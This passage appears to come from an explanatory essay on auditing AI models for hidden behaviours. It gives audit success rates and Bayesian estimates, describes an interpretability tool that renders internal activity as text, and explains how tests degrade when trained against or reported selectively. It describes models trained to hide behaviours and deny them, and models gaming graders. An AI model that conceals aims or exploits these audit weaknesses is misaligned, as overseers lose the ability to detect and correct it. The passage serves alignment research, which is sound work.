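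The team's training method affected the investigator's success as much as the choice of tool did. The hardest models to investigate were those the team had taught a behaviour through example conversations and then trained, with the stronger of two methods, not to confess it. The investigator's average success rate on these models was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

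These success rates show how reassuring it should be when an audit finds nothing. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a hidden behaviour, and the audit never reports one that isn't there. If the audit finds a real one with probability q, then after it finds nothing, the probability that the model has no hidden behaviour is 1 / (2 − q).

| Audit | Chance of finding a hidden behaviour | Probability there is none, if the audit finds nothing |
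|---|---|---|
| Hardest models, average over tools | 22.2% | 56% |
| All models, conversation only | 35.5% | 61% |
| All models, best tool | 58.0% | 70% |
| Easiest models, best tool | 86.6% | 88% |

Repeating the same audit adds less than these figures suggest, because an approach that missed a behaviour once will often miss it again. A real hidden aim could also be harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour through narrow extra training, which they note may leave clearer traces than an aim that develops gradually. But the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a stronger one might do better.

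### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, could in principle distinguish two systems with identical outputs. One tool from Anthropic uses two trained copies of a model. The first turns a pattern of internal activity into a written explanation, and the second tries to rebuild the pattern from that explanation alone. Training rewards explanations that allow an accurate reconstruction.

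Anthropic tested the tool on a model like the one from the 2025 audit. An automated auditor that had the tool but not the training data identified the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors using other interpretability tools. This improvement matters because earlier tools had worked by leading the auditor back to the training data, and in practice there may be no obvious data to find. But the auditor still missed the motive in at least 85% of attempts, so finding no hidden motive would not show that a model has none.

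The explanations can also be wrong. One quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text the model was reading. Researchers can catch an error like that by checking the transcript, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning the same way. Reconstruction accuracy is a proxy for a true explanation, so the tool has a version of the problem it is meant to help solve. Anthropic looks for themes that recur across many explanations and tries to confirm them by other methods.

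Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reported that Anthropic's team had shifted from its long-term goal of fully explaining neural networks to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had described a similar change by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier. Anthropic's team changed direction partly because reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems in future. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

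### When a test becomes a target

A test from outside training works because training has not yet pushed misaligned systems to pass it. If developers add the test to the reward, they raise the chance that a misaligned system passes, and the likelihood ratio falls towards 1, as it did for the reward score. Some of the systems may really improve, but developers can no longer use the test to tell which ones. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour may change what a model believes its grader rewards without changing its preferences.

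This applies to interpretability too. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on Anthropic's tool, argues that rewarding a model for harmless-looking translations would encourage it to satisfy the reader, making the translations less useful in an audit.

A test can lose its value even if nobody trains on it. Suppose that a training method produces either only aligned versions of a model or only misaligned ones, and that each aligned version has an 80% chance of passing some test, while each misaligned version has a 20% chance. If the two possibilities start out equally likely, a pass by a single version makes it 80% likely that the method produces aligned versions. Now suppose that the developer tests ten versions and announces only that at least one passed. A method that produces misaligned versions would get at least one pass 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), so the announcement raises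 the probability that the method produces aligned versions from 50% to just 53%.

Much of that loss comes from how the result is reported. If the developer also disclosed that eight of the ten versions had passed, the result would be strong evidence for the method, and two passes out of ten would be equally strong evidence against it. Developers can also use a failed test to find the cause of a problem without rewarding the model for passing. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, Anthropic used its translation tool to find the training data responsible. Correcting such data selects for passing the test much less strongly than training the model to pass it does. But a developer who keeps making changes until the model passes is still selecting on the result, and needs a different test for the final check.
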